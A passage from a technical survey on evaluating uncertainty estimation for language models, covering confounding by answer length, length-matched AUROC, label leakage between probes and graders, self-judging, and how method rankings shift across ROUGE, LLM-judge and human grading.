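Reasoning models make it easier to isolate the link between length and correctness. They write a long chain of reasoning before a short final answer, and the grader usually checks only the final answer, so the extra words in a long chain can't lower a word-overlap score.

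Wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning chains. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran three reasoning models on four benchmarks and found that the median wrong response was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so length was informative on average but unreliable for judging a single answer.

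In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) graded final answers by exact match after normalization. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, length alone had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 for all eight models tested. The range was 0.757 to 0.965 across the open-ended mathematics sets and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

Althoubi attributes the difference to the format of the answers. In open-ended mathematics, output length varies widely with the difficulty of the problem, whereas responses to multiple-choice questions vary less in length. This would also explain why Siddartha Devic and colleagues, who tested models mostly on knowledge and multiple-choice questions, found lower AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models. They credited reasoning training with making length informative, but the highest value on MATH-500 in Althoubi's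 study came from Gemma 3 27B, which had no such training.

Even exact-match grading introduces some bias. Althoubi counts a multiple-choice response as wrong if the program can't find one of the offered options in it, and these responses tend to be longer, especially those from Gemma models. This somewhat inflates the AUROC of answer length on multiple-choice questions but doesn't affect the mathematics results.

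Answer length can also account for a signal that appears to measure a model's expressed doubt. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3 8B's MATH-500 outputs gave an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length predicts, the AUROC was 0.474, slightly below chance.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Length matching tests whether a method has information beyond length. Braun and colleagues sort the responses by token count, divide them into ten bins of about equal size, compute the AUROC within each bin, and average the results:

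length-matched AUROC = Σ (n_b / N) · AUROC_b

Here n_b is the number of responses in bin b, and N is the total number of responses. Suppose a test has 100 short answers, 80 of them correct, and 100 long answers, 20 of them correct. A method that only distinguishes short from long has an ordinary AUROC of 0.80. It gives every answer within a bin the same score, so its length-matched AUROC is 0.50.

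Braun and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA, Omni-MATH and TriviaQA, and generated three responses to each question with Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. They excluded responses that reached the token limit or had no readable answer. The table shows averages over models and benchmarks. Braun and colleagues call mean token entropy "predictive entropy", but other papers use that name for the entropy over whole answers.

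| Method | Ordinary AUROC | Length-matched AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Feature-Gaps | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.677 | 0.626 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Length ranked fourth of 13 before matching and last afterwards, as its score fell by 16.2 percentage points. The score stayed slightly above 0.5, presumably because responses within a bin still differ in length. TokUR, which sums over all tokens how much their probabilities change under small random changes to the model's weights, dropped from second to ninth. U-Lens, the paper's own method, which combines mean token entropy with an estimate of doubt from the hidden states, ranked first both times.

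Maximum token entropy lost more than the mean did. It uses only the most uncertain step in a response, and a response of 10,000 tokens has more chances to contain a very uncertain step than one of 100.

For Magistral, matching responses by length *raised* the AUROC of several methods that average over tokens. Mean token entropy, for example, went from 0.608 to 0.626. Averaging could explain this increase if it overcorrects for length and makes long responses look too certain. If long responses are also more often wrong, this overcorrection lowers AUROC when responses of different lengths are compared, and matching removes that effect.

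Matching only compares existing responses, so Braun and colleagues also ran an experiment on the scores. They chose 24 easy questions, such as "What color is snow?", and inserted a count ("1, 2, 3...") of up to 20,000 tokens where Gemma 4's reasoning would go. They checked that the model's preferred answer stayed the same. As the count got longer, TokUR and summed token surprisal rose, while the averaged measures moved towards the low value of the predictable filler. Because correctness never changed, these shifts came purely from how each score combines its tokens. The repetition test was a similar intervention on the grade rather than the uncertainty score.

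Length matching has some recent precedents. Braun and colleagues cite two 2026 papers on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once rather than writing strictly from left to right. In one, Yansi Li, Gongshen Liu and Zhuosheng Zhang grouped outputs by word count and recomputed uncertainty measures within each group. The other, by Guan-Ming Chiu and Jeng-Yue Liu, concerns whether a model's output is functionally correct. In 2025, Juyeon Heo and colleagues found that correct and incorrect responses differ systematically in length, and built a length-neutral benchmark for instruction following.

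Experimenters can also control length when they write the questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) contains 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too ambiguous to answer. The questions in each set share a subject and call for answers of similar form and length, which makes it easier to compare methods across the three kinds of question. Within each kind, however, correct and wrong answers can still differ in length.

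### Whether controlling for length discards useful evidence

One objection to length matching is that hard questions need long answers. If so, answer length is evidence of a question's difficulty, and matching unfairly lowers the score of a method that uses it.

Vashurin and colleagues found that the objection has force for some tasks. Translation quality hardly varied with length, because the source sentence largely determines how long a translation is. On grade-school mathematics problems accuracy fell as answers got longer, and summaries got slightly better. They therefore correct the uncertainty score u in two steps. First they subtract û, the uncertainty that a straight line predicts from length alone. Then, for tasks where quality depends on length, they put the real trend back by subtracting q̂, the quality that a second line predicts from length:

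corrected score = u − û − q̂

For mathematics, predicted quality falls as answers get longer, so subtracting it raises the uncertainty of long answers. The correction reportedly improved results across translation, summarization and mathematics, even for methods that already normalized for length.

The second step depends on the grader, however. If the quality scores came from ROUGE-L F1, the second line would predict low quality for long answers and put the grader's bias back into the uncertainty score. The formula also requires u and q̂ to be on comparable scales, because a sum of log probabilities can run into the hundreds, and a quality score between 0 and 1 would then make almost no difference.

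Matching may also remove less information about difficulty than the objection assumes, because questions with equally long answers can differ greatly in difficulty. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, went further and compared only answers to the same problem. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems, and a program checked the final answers. Mallappa computed a separate AUROC for each problem that had both correct and wrong chains, then averaged them.

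| Score | MATH500 (31 problems) | GSM8K (96 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Length, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length still predicted correctness when problem difficulty was held fixed, so it must also carry information about the particular attempt. This is perhaps because a chain of reasoning that has gone wrong takes longer to reach an answer.

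DeepConf averages the model's confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average in the chain. A longer chain has more windows, so its lowest average tends to be lower by chance alone. Within individual MATH500 chains, the score fell by 0.74 as the scored portion grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the same confidence values, which destroys the slow drifts that survive averaging, the score fell by only 0.15. Once Mallappa removed the part of the score that length predicts, no measurable signal remained, though the small number of usable MATH500 problems makes that estimate imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.372 to 0.607).

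Braun and colleagues seem to contradict this, because DeepConf lost only 1.8 percentage points when they matched for length. Their version averages confidence over the whole response, which avoids the problem with the minimum. But Mallappa reports that average confidence also fell to chance once length was removed. A more likely explanation is that Braun and colleagues compare answers to different questions, so average confidence can still reflect how hard each question is. Much of what survives length matching may therefore be the evidence of difficulty that, according to the objection, is lost. The models also differ greatly in size, which could matter.

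Whether to match answers on length depends on the experimenter's goal. If the goal is only to decide which answers to withhold, and the grader is sound, there is no reason to ignore length. The ordinary AUROC is then the relevant figure, and a method has to beat length alone, which takes almost no computation. Testing whether a method detects anything beyond length requires the AUROC on length-matched answers.

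Even in practical use, a method whose score depends mainly on length could become much less useful on a new kind of question. When Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to four other benchmarks, the AUROC of length fell for all eight models, by between 0.079 and 0.220. For six of them, it fell more than the AUROC of any other signal.

Matching answers by length can't correct for a grader that itself penalizes length. If every reference has one or two words and the ROUGE-L F1 threshold is 0.3, every answer longer than eleven words would be rejected. AUROC would be undefined in bins that contain only such answers, because it requires both accepted and rejected answers.

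## Methods and graders that share a model or training labels

Even among answers of similar length, an uncertainty method can gain from a grader's mistakes if the two rely on the same labels or on the same or similar models. A probe may have been trained on the grader's labels. The same language model may both express confidence in an answer and grade it. Or one entailment model may group the sampled answers while a similar one grades them.

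Researchers have partly tested the effect of shared training labels. Santilli and colleagues argue that sharing a language model could inflate a method's AUROC, but did not measure the effect. The case against sharing an entailment model also relies on an argument, together with separate measurements.

### Probes that learn the grader's mistakes

If a grader rejects correct answers when they are hedged, as in "It was probably Darwin", a probe trained on its grades learns to treat signs of hedging in the hidden states as signs of error. If the same grader also supplies the test grades, the probe gets credit for flagging hedged answers as wrong even when they are correct.

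For example, suppose that of 100 answers, 50 are correct and plainly worded, 10 are correct but hedged, and 40 are wrong. The grader accepts only the first 50. The table compares a perfect detector of wrong answers with a probe that perfectly predicts the grader's verdicts (tied pairs count as half).

| Method | AUROC with the grader's labels | True AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector of wrong answers | 0.90 | 1.00 |
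| Perfect predictor of the grader | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The perfect detector gets a lower measured AUROC because it gives the ten hedged answers the same low uncertainty as the other correct ones. As in the result of Menon and colleagues, the method that predicts the grader gets the highest measured AUROC. Most uncertainty methods have no way to target the grader's verdicts, but a probe trained on those verdicts learns to predict them directly.

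A probe can learn a grader's mistakes only if they follow a pattern detectable in the hidden states. Random mistakes add noise to the probe's training labels without helping it predict the grader's judgments.

Santilli and colleagues trained two probes. According to their appendix, one used labels from the judge Qwen2.5 72B and the other used labels from ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 0.5. Qwen2.5 72B was also one of the seven test graders, so the first probe's training labels and that grader's test grades came from the same model. Another test grader, ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1.0, differed from the second probe's label source only in its threshold. For a one-word reference, the two thresholds give identical grades because recall is either 0 or 1. For a two-word reference, one matching word is enough at 0.5 but not at 1.0.

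The probes' large changes in rank between graders could come partly from leaked labels, but Santilli and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of length. Their design does contain the right comparison, however. Let A(J, R) be the AUROC of a judge-trained probe tested with ROUGE grades, and so on for the other combinations. The advantage of matching labels is

advantage = [A(J, J) − A(R, J)] − [A(J, R) − A(R, R)]

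Suppose the judge-trained probe scores 0.80 with the judge's grades and 0.70 with ROUGE's, while the ROUGE-trained probe scores 0.76 and 0.74. Each probe wins by 0.04 under the grader that supplied its training labels, so switching graders changes the gap between the probes by 0.08. Independent grading errors could shrink the gap by different amounts under the two graders, but they could not reverse it. We would still need human grades to find out which probe is better at detecting wrong answers.

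### Checking the labels and changing the judge

In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained detectors on the hidden states of three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using four question-answering datasets. GPT-5 mini supplied the labels for both training and testing. They considered it infeasible to grade enough of their models' answers by hand, so they checked GPT-5 mini against the human labels that come with TruthfulQA.

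| Human label | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 897 | 83 |
| incorrect | 4 | 869 |

The two agree on 95.3% of the 1,853 answers, but the judge rejected 8.5% of the correct answers and accepted only 0.5% of the incorrect ones. Fujikawa and Sato report that the wrongly rejected answers were typically hedged or incompletely phrased, a pattern that a probe could learn. With these counts, a perfect detector of wrong answers would have an AUROC of about 0.95 against the judge's labels, and a probe that had also learned the judge's mistakes could reach 1.

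The agreement figure is probably somewhat too high. Fujikawa and Sato had GPT-5 mini recheck each answer it rejected, using its own knowledge, and discarded the answer if the second verdict was favorable. This removed 147 of the 2,000 sampled answers. Had they kept the original verdicts, agreement would have been between 88.3% and 95.7%, depending on how many of the 147 were truly correct. The same filter removed about 3% of the TriviaQA answers in their main data, but 18% to 25% of the SQuAD answers.

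A larger gap is that the human labels do not cover the answers that the detectors scored. The check establishes that GPT-5 mini is a fairly accurate judge on TruthfulQA, but not whether the judge's mistakes on the other datasets are detectable from the hidden states or whether the detectors learned them.

A second check comes closer to testing for leakage. Fujikawa and Sato had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a judge from another company, grade a sample of 3,600 test answers under the same criterion. They did not retrain the detectors. Sonnet then used web search to recheck 2,013 answers that either did not contain a reference answer word for word or had received different grades from the judges.

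The detectors differ in how they combine information from the tokens. Max pooling keeps the highest value of each learned feature across the answer, and mean pooling averages the values. HaMI, an earlier method, scores every token and averages the top tenth of the scores. HaMI (SP) also uses the share of five sampled answers that have the same meaning. The semantic entropy probe is a low-compute substitute for semantic entropy and needs no sampled answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

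| Detector | GPT-5 mini | Sonnet | Sonnet with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 0.897 | 0.879 | 0.883 |
| HaMI (SP) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| Mean pooling | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| HaMI | 0.867 | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.811 | 0.787 | 0.787 |

Every detector did worse under the unfamiliar judge, which is expected if the detectors had learned some patterns in GPT-5 mini's grading. Without web search, the losses were small, between 0.013 and 0.024 for all seven tested, and the detectors' ranking did not change.

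But leakage is only one possible cause. The largest losses, 0.04 to 0.06, came on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where Sonnet accepted more answers that listed only some of the required items. The detectors had learned from labels that treated many partial lists as wrong, so their losses there could come as much from the difference in standards as from learning GPT-5 mini's mistakes. Sonnet's grades could also be noisier, in which case a method with no training would lose about as much. Fujikawa and Sato included no such method in this test, so their results don't show how much loss comes from changing the judge alone.

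Fujikawa and Sato describe all their detectors as trained on GPT-5 mini's labels, including the semantic entropy probe, which originally learns to predict semantic entropy instead of grades. If the probe had been trained in its original form, it might have served as a control, and the fact that it lost the most would count against leakage as the main explanation. Fujikawa and Sato also chose each detector's layer and training checkpoint by its AUROC on validation answers that GPT-5 mini had graded. Through such choices, a grader can influence even a method whose training uses no grades.

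### Separate judges for training and testing

Hoche and colleagues used different judges from the start. Their method replaces the entailment model in semantic entropy and similar measures with an encoder trained to recognise when two answers to a question state the same fact. For training data, they sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions and had Qwen2.5 32B mark each one correct or wrong. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one wrong one. They then trained the encoder to place two correct answers to the same question closer together and a wrong one farther away.

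Llama 3.1 70B then graded the test answers, which came from other models and datasets. Hoche and colleagues say they had no specific reason to expect a dependency between the two sets of labels, but that using different judges rules one out "by construction".

Testing with a different judge from the one used in training removes only the mistakes peculiar to one model. Both judges here compared each answer with the dataset's reference rather than assessing its truth independently. If a type of question tends to have references that are too narrow, both will tend to reject the same correct answers. Hoche and colleagues also did not repeat the test with the training judge, so their experiment prevents some leakage but doesn't show how much there would have been.

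Their encoder can benefit less from leaked labels than an ordinary probe can, because it never predicts whether an answer is correct. In one example, it gave two paraphrases of a correct answer a similarity of 0.975 and two paraphrases of a wrong answer 0.980. Grading mistakes could still affect it indirectly. If the training judge rejects hedged answers, training moves their embeddings away from those of plain answers that state the same fact. A question that draws both kinds of answer at test time then gets a higher uncertainty score, and the method scores better if the test judge also rejects hedged answers.

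Such mistakes would matter most when the method trains on correct and rejected answers to the same question, because only this kind of training depends on the judge to tell the two apart. In an ablation by Hoche and colleagues, it gave one variant of their method a mean AUROC of 0.759, compared with 0.705 when the wrong answers came from different questions. The most likely reason for the improvement is that the encoder had to learn factual differences instead of differences in topic.

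### The same model as answerer and judge

Using the same language model for the uncertainty method and the grader can distort a comparison even when neither involves any training. Suppose a model has learned that *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1869, when the correct year is 1859. Asked for the author, it answers "Charles Darwin, in 1869" and states high confidence. If the same model then grades the answer for factual correctness against the reference "Charles Darwin", the same error may lead it to accept the date. The stated confidence would then get credit for being high on a wrong answer.

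The risk depends on the judge's instructions. A judge told to reject every claim the reference does not support would reject the date, regardless of what it learned in training. The factual prompt of Valjakka and colleagues has the judge assess the date from what it learned in training. A judge given no reference has to grade the whole answer this way.

Santilli and colleagues list this overlap among the limitations of LLM judges, but expect its effect to be modest because judges make relatively few errors. That is only partly reassuring, because Amit and colleagues calculated that even a few wrong grades can matter if they fall on the most damaging answers. Santilli and colleagues also suggest that a judge and a method based on stated confidence might both respond to vocabulary or writing style, which would correlate their errors even if they shared no factual mistake.

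Their own experiment has a mild overlap, because Qwen2.5 72B judged answers from Qwen2.5 7B as well as from three models of other families. All 450 human-graded answers came from Qwen2.5 7B, so the judge's good agreement with people was measured only on answers from its own model family. None of the eight uncertainty methods asked a model to state its confidence, so the experiment could not test the case they were worried about.

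Valjakka and colleagues let two models judge their own answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted when given the factual prompt, calculated from the reported error counts. Qwen2.5 7B, which wrote none of the answers, serves as a comparison.

| Judge | Llama's wrong answers | Gemma's wrong answers | Mistral's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63% (own) | 51% | 76% |
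| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 33% (own) | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26% | 31% | 34% |

Neither model was most lenient towards itself, since both accepted more of Mistral's wrong answers than of their own. Gemma accepted only slightly more of its own than Qwen did. The results cover only two small models, which gave 114 and 134 wrong answers, and Valjakka and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that self-judging is unbiased.

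Even a judge that does not favor its own answers on average could distort a comparison of uncertainty methods, if the wrong answers it accepts are the ones in which the model was most confident. Valjakka and colleagues graded answers but did not score the uncertainty of those answers, so their data can't show whether this happens. An experimenter could test this by having a related judge, an unrelated judge and people grade the same answers, then comparing the AUROC of the model's stated confidence under the three sets of grades.

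### Entailment models that group and grade

Some graders perform almost the same task as the entailment model that groups samples for semantic entropy. For example, an entailment model might not recognise that Bombay and Mumbai are the same city. If five of ten samples say "Bombay" and five say "Mumbai", the model puts them in two groups, and semantic entropy is 0.69 instead of 0. If the same model also grades the greedy answer "Bombay" against the reference "Mumbai", it marks the answer wrong. The evaluation then rewards semantic entropy for assigning high uncertainty to a correct answer.

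The shared weakness can also hurt the method. If all ten samples are "Bombay", semantic entropy is zero but the grader still rejects the answer, so the method's score drops. The net effect depends on how often the wording that the grader misjudges also varies among the samples.

Hoche and colleagues measured how often an entailment model, a version of DeBERTa, fails at each of the two tasks. To test grouping, they paired the shortest and longest correct samples for 1,000 NQ-Open questions. The model gave these pairs an average entailment probability of only 0.29. To test grading, they paired 1,000 correct sentences with their references, and the average was 0.27. Most of these pairs also differ in length, so the figures do not isolate problems such as alternative names. They also do not show that the failures occur on the same questions, which would distort an AUROC. Hoche and colleagues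 graded their main experiment with an LLM judge and so avoided the overlap.

Santilli and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of shared errors. They grouped samples with DeBERTa to compute semantic entropy, and one of their graders was AlignScore, whose training data also include entailment examples. If shared errors had a large effect, semantic entropy should have ranked noticeably higher under AlignScore than under the prompted judge. The ranking was fairly stable across these two graders, which makes a large effect unlikely, although they did not test for a small one.

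The results of Fujikawa and Sato offer a similar hint. HaMI (SP) groups its samples with GPT-4o mini, a relative of the judge GPT-5 mini, whereas plain HaMI does no grouping. If the two GPT models made the same mistakes about which answers are equivalent, HaMI (SP) should have lost more than plain HaMI when Sonnet replaced GPT-5 mini as the judge. HaMI (SP) lost 0.015, and plain HaMI lost 0.016.

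## How far scores and rankings move when the grader changes

Researchers can measure a grader's influence by keeping the answers and uncertainty scores fixed and changing only the grades. Santilli and colleagues did this with seven graders and found that the ranking of methods shifted. Three other groups have published figures on the size of such shifts. Two compared automatic graders only with one another, which shows where they disagree but not which ranking is right. The third also had people grade the answers.

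### Six detectors graded twice

*The Illusion of Progress* regrades answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to 11,602 questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The graders are again ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3 and the judge GPT-4o mini. Two of the six detectors are new here. Length-normalized entropy is predictive entropy computed from each sample's average log-probability per token. LogDet, another measure of how widely one answer's hidden states scatter, is the log-determinant of their covariance matrix.

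The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets, without examples in the prompt.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
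| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

For Llama, ROUGE-L ranked eRank first, EigenScore second and semantic entropy third, but the three were almost tied. Under the judge, semantic entropy ranked first, followed by perplexity, EigenScore and eRank. Mistral's scores changed more, and semantic entropy again replaced a hidden-state method in first place.

Janiak and colleagues adapted eRank to detect hallucinations, and it looked promising until they changed the grader. They report it as a negative result and an example of how ROUGE can mislead developers of new methods. They expected a *low* eRank to signal a hallucination, because it means the model's representations have collapsed into few dimensions. But eRank rises with answer length and ROUGE-L marks long answers wrong, so the good score under ROUGE-L probably came from a high eRank predicting which answers would be marked wrong.

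AUROC was higher under the judge than under ROUGE-L in eight of the 36 combinations of detector, model and dataset. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, for instance, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 and that of perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. If ROUGE-L's grading errors there had little to do with the uncertainty scores, they would have pulled both AUROCs towards 0.5, and a more accurate grader would undo some of that.

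For Mistral, the correlation between the methods' AUROCs under ROUGE-L and under the judge was 0.55, so a method's score under ROUGE-L was only a rough guide to its score under the judge. The judge also makes mistakes, so its AUROCs are estimates of the true ones, and they are better estimates than ROUGE-L's only to the extent that the judge agrees more with people.

### The 45.9% drop

The abstract of the paper mentions performance drops of "up to 45.9%". This figure comes from perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC went from 0.852 under ROUGE-L to 0.584 under the judge. Janiak and colleagues divided the difference by the lower number, whereas a percentage drop normally refers to the starting value:

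(0.852 − 0.584) / 0.584 = 45.9%

(0.852 − 0.584) / 0.852 = 31.5%

They do divide by the ROUGE-L figure when comparing prompts with and without examples, so eRank's fall from 0.765 to 0.638 for Llama appears as 20.2% in one place (an average of three percentages, one per dataset) and 16.7% in another.

Neither percentage suits AUROC well, because random guessing already scores 0.5. Perplexity's advantage over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of 76%. Absolute differences in AUROC, such as the drop of 0.268 here, are easier to compare.

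A more serious problem is that Janiak and colleagues seem to have scored each detector in whichever direction worked better. Mistral's perplexity falls with answer length, so the 0.852 would then come from treating *low* perplexity as the sign of an error. Used in the normal way, perplexity would have scored 0.148. Switching to the judge would then have raised its AUROC to 0.584 or 0.416, depending on the direction used for the second figure. The two graders still disagree strongly in this example, but it may be little evidence of how far anyone had overestimated perplexity.

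EigenScore does not have this problem, because it rises with answer length for both models. On the same Mistral answers, its AUROC fell by 23%, from 0.873 to 0.669.

### What examples in the prompt change

With five examples in the prompt, the models' answers looked more like the references, and the two graders produced more similar AUROCs. Rankings did not always become more similar. One can measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

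ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The table shows the results for the average AUROCs of the six detectors.

| Model | Examples | Average change in AUROC between graders | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 0.053 | 0.49 |
| Llama | five | 0.018 | 0.83 |
| Mistral | none | 0.122 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | five | 0.082 | 0.03 |

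For Llama, the examples brought the two graders' scores and rankings closer together, and perplexity ranked first under both (0.783 and 0.784). For Mistral, the scores also moved closer, but the rankings no longer agreed. Perplexity fell from second under ROUGE-L (0.777) to last under the judge (0.635), while semantic entropy rose from fifth (0.750) to first (0.732).

Six methods are too few to estimate a rank correlation precisely, and some of these differences are tiny. Under ROUGE-L, semantic entropy ranked fifth but was only 0.010 behind third place. Perplexity's fall is harder to dismiss, since it went from leading semantic entropy by 0.027 to trailing it by 0.097.

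Janiak and colleagues conclude that examples make evaluation more reliable, but suspect that some of the improvement comes from better-matching formats rather than better factual assessment. Mistral's results add a reason for caution, because the gap between graders can shrink while a different method still ranks first under each one.

### Agreement between rankings

Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked a wider set of 14 uncertainty scores, two of which were answer lengths, under each grader. They then computed Spearman's correlation between the rankings for every pair of graders. The graders included several versions of ROUGE and BLEU, and judges that differed in model and prompt.

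On SQuAD and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the rankings differed mainly between the judges and the word-overlap graders. BLEU and ROUGE-2 were exceptions, with rankings closer to the judges' than to those of the other ROUGE variants. ROUGE variants that gave nearly the same grades also gave nearly the same rankings.

That result is odd because both graders handle one-word references badly. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the software most researchers use also returns zero when the answer has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2 or fewer than four for BLEU. ROUGE-2 might agree with the judges because it gives the shortest answers a zero, which would offset part of the usual overlap bias toward short answers, but nobody has tested this.

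Ielanskyi and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that judges may be the most reliable of the approximate graders, "although not universally". The correlations only weakly support that conclusion, because two graders can agree on a ranking when they share a bias, and a grader with obvious faults can produce a ranking similar to a good grader's by chance.

AlignScore's rankings always formed a cluster of their own here, separate from both groups, although Santilli and colleagues found that it agreed well with both people and a prompted judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used the smaller "base" version with its default settings and think adjustments might improve its agreement with the other graders. The two studies also used different models and datasets. Until someone runs the same configuration on both, AlignScore's stability in one study is not a good reason to expect it in another.

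### Choosing the most favorable grader

If rankings depend on the grader, a researcher could choose the grader that makes a favored method look best. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could improve a method's ranking. They averaged over many judge configurations to get a reference ranking. For each method, they then looked for the grader and settings that most improved its position, and counted how often it reached the top three.

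The table shows some of the results. SentenceSAR is an entropy that gives less weight to samples that resemble other samples. TokenSAR weights each token by how much the answer's meaning changes without it. Minimum token probability scores an answer by the probability of its least likely token.

| Method | Top three, reference judges | Top three, most favorable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.562 | 0.667 |
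| SentenceSAR | 0.438 | 0.556 |
| Sequence probability of the greedy answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| P(True) | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.000 | 0.188 |

Minimum token probability gained the most top-three finishes, going from one test in eight to one in two. Answer length, which does not estimate uncertainty, went from under a third of the tests to more than half, as often as the most successful method reached the top three under the reference judges.

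Only three methods can be in the top three of any one ranking, so the top-three frequencies of all methods should add up to about 3. For the 14 scores, they add up to 2.9 with the reference judges and 5.3 with the favorable graders. This means that on an average test, about five methods could each reach the top three with a favorable grader.

The gains varied by method. TokenSAR gained nothing and looked good only occasionally, whichever grader was used. Length-normalized semantic entropy gained little because it already did well. The methods that gained most depend on token probabilities or on length, and an overlap grader's bias can help them.

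The two columns may not cover exactly the same tests, because most of the frequencies are multiples of one sixteenth but four of those for favorable graders are multiples of one ninth. It is also unclear from the description whether a method could use a different grader for each dataset. A published paper would usually use one grader throughout, which leaves less room for gains from choosing a favorable one.

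The experiment measures how much a researcher could gain by choosing a favorable grader, not whether anyone has done so. But an honest researcher can get a similar result unintentionally by copying the grader from the paper that introduced a related method. There are many variants to copy, since the published thresholds for ROUGE-L alone range from 0.1 to 1.0.

### Human grades as the yardstick

To find out which rankings were right, Ilia and Aziz had four models answer 100 questions from TriviaQA and 100 ambiguous and 100 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. Pairing each model with each kind of question gives 12 settings of 100 answers, and a person graded all 1,200.

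They scored the answers with seven uncertainty methods: sequence probability, perplexity, predictive entropy, semantic entropy, semantic confidence, P(True) and stated confidence. In each setting they ranked the methods by AUROC, once with the human grades and once with each automatic grader's.

The study grouped graders by F1, which here measures how well a grader identified the answers that people had marked correct. Graders with an F1 above 0.7 counted as good, those between 0.3 and 0.7 as medium, and the rest as bad. On Llama 8B's trivia answers, the good group included both LLM judges and ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1. ROUGE-L with the common threshold of 0.3 was medium, and exact match was bad. People marked any answer correct if it contained a reference answer, which favors graders that tolerate extra words.

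In that setting, stated confidence was the best method under the human grades, with an AUROC of 0.92. Its AUROC fell by an average of 0.11 under the good graders, 0.22 under the medium ones and 0.19 under the bad ones, and its average rank fell to 2.3, 4.3 and 4.4 respectively. Semantic entropy, which ranked fourth with 0.76, lost only 0.03 under the good and the medium graders.

The next table averages these changes over all 12 settings (11 for the medium graders, since one setting had no medium grader). The first row shows the method that scored best under the human grades in each setting.

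| Rank with human grades | Human AUROC | Change, good graders | Change, medium graders | Change, bad graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.78 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Fourth | 0.67 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Seventh | 0.58 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.12 |

With bad graders, the comparison carried almost no information about which method was better. The truly best of the seven methods had an average rank of 4.4 and the truly worst 4.1, while a random ordering would give each an average of 4. With good graders, their average ranks were 1.7 and 6.2.

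A good F1 still does not guarantee a good ranking. Ilia and Aziz compared each grader's ranking with the human one using rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives extra weight to the top places:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · (share of the top d methods that the two rankings have in common)

The sum runs over depths d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With p set to 0.9, agreement about first place counts roughly twice as much as agreement about all seven. Graders with higher F1 tended to do better, but graders with almost the same F1 differed considerably, even in the range from 0.8 to 0.9. Kendall's τ, which weights all places equally, gave similar results.

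F1 can hide such differences because it counts wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers together. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct. One grader rejects 20 of them and makes no other mistake, while another accepts all 60 but also accepts 30 wrong answers. Both graders have an F1 of 0.80. But if a method is very confident about all the misgraded answers, the first grader's errors count against it and the second's count in its favor.

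F1 also ignores wrong answers that a grader correctly rejects. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, a grader that accepts every answer has an F1 of 0.82. It would count as good by this standard, even though AUROC is undefined under its grades because it marks no answer as wrong.

### Where the errors fall along the confidence scale

To see why similar graders affect methods differently, Ilia and Aziz plotted each grader's mistakes against each method's confidence. The methods' raw scores have different ranges, so they first converted the scores to probabilities with a logistic regression fitted to the human grades. This conversion keeps the order of the answers, except that it reverses scores where a high value means uncertainty.

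The simplest version of their analysis assumes a system that gives an answer when its confidence is above 0.5 and withholds it otherwise.

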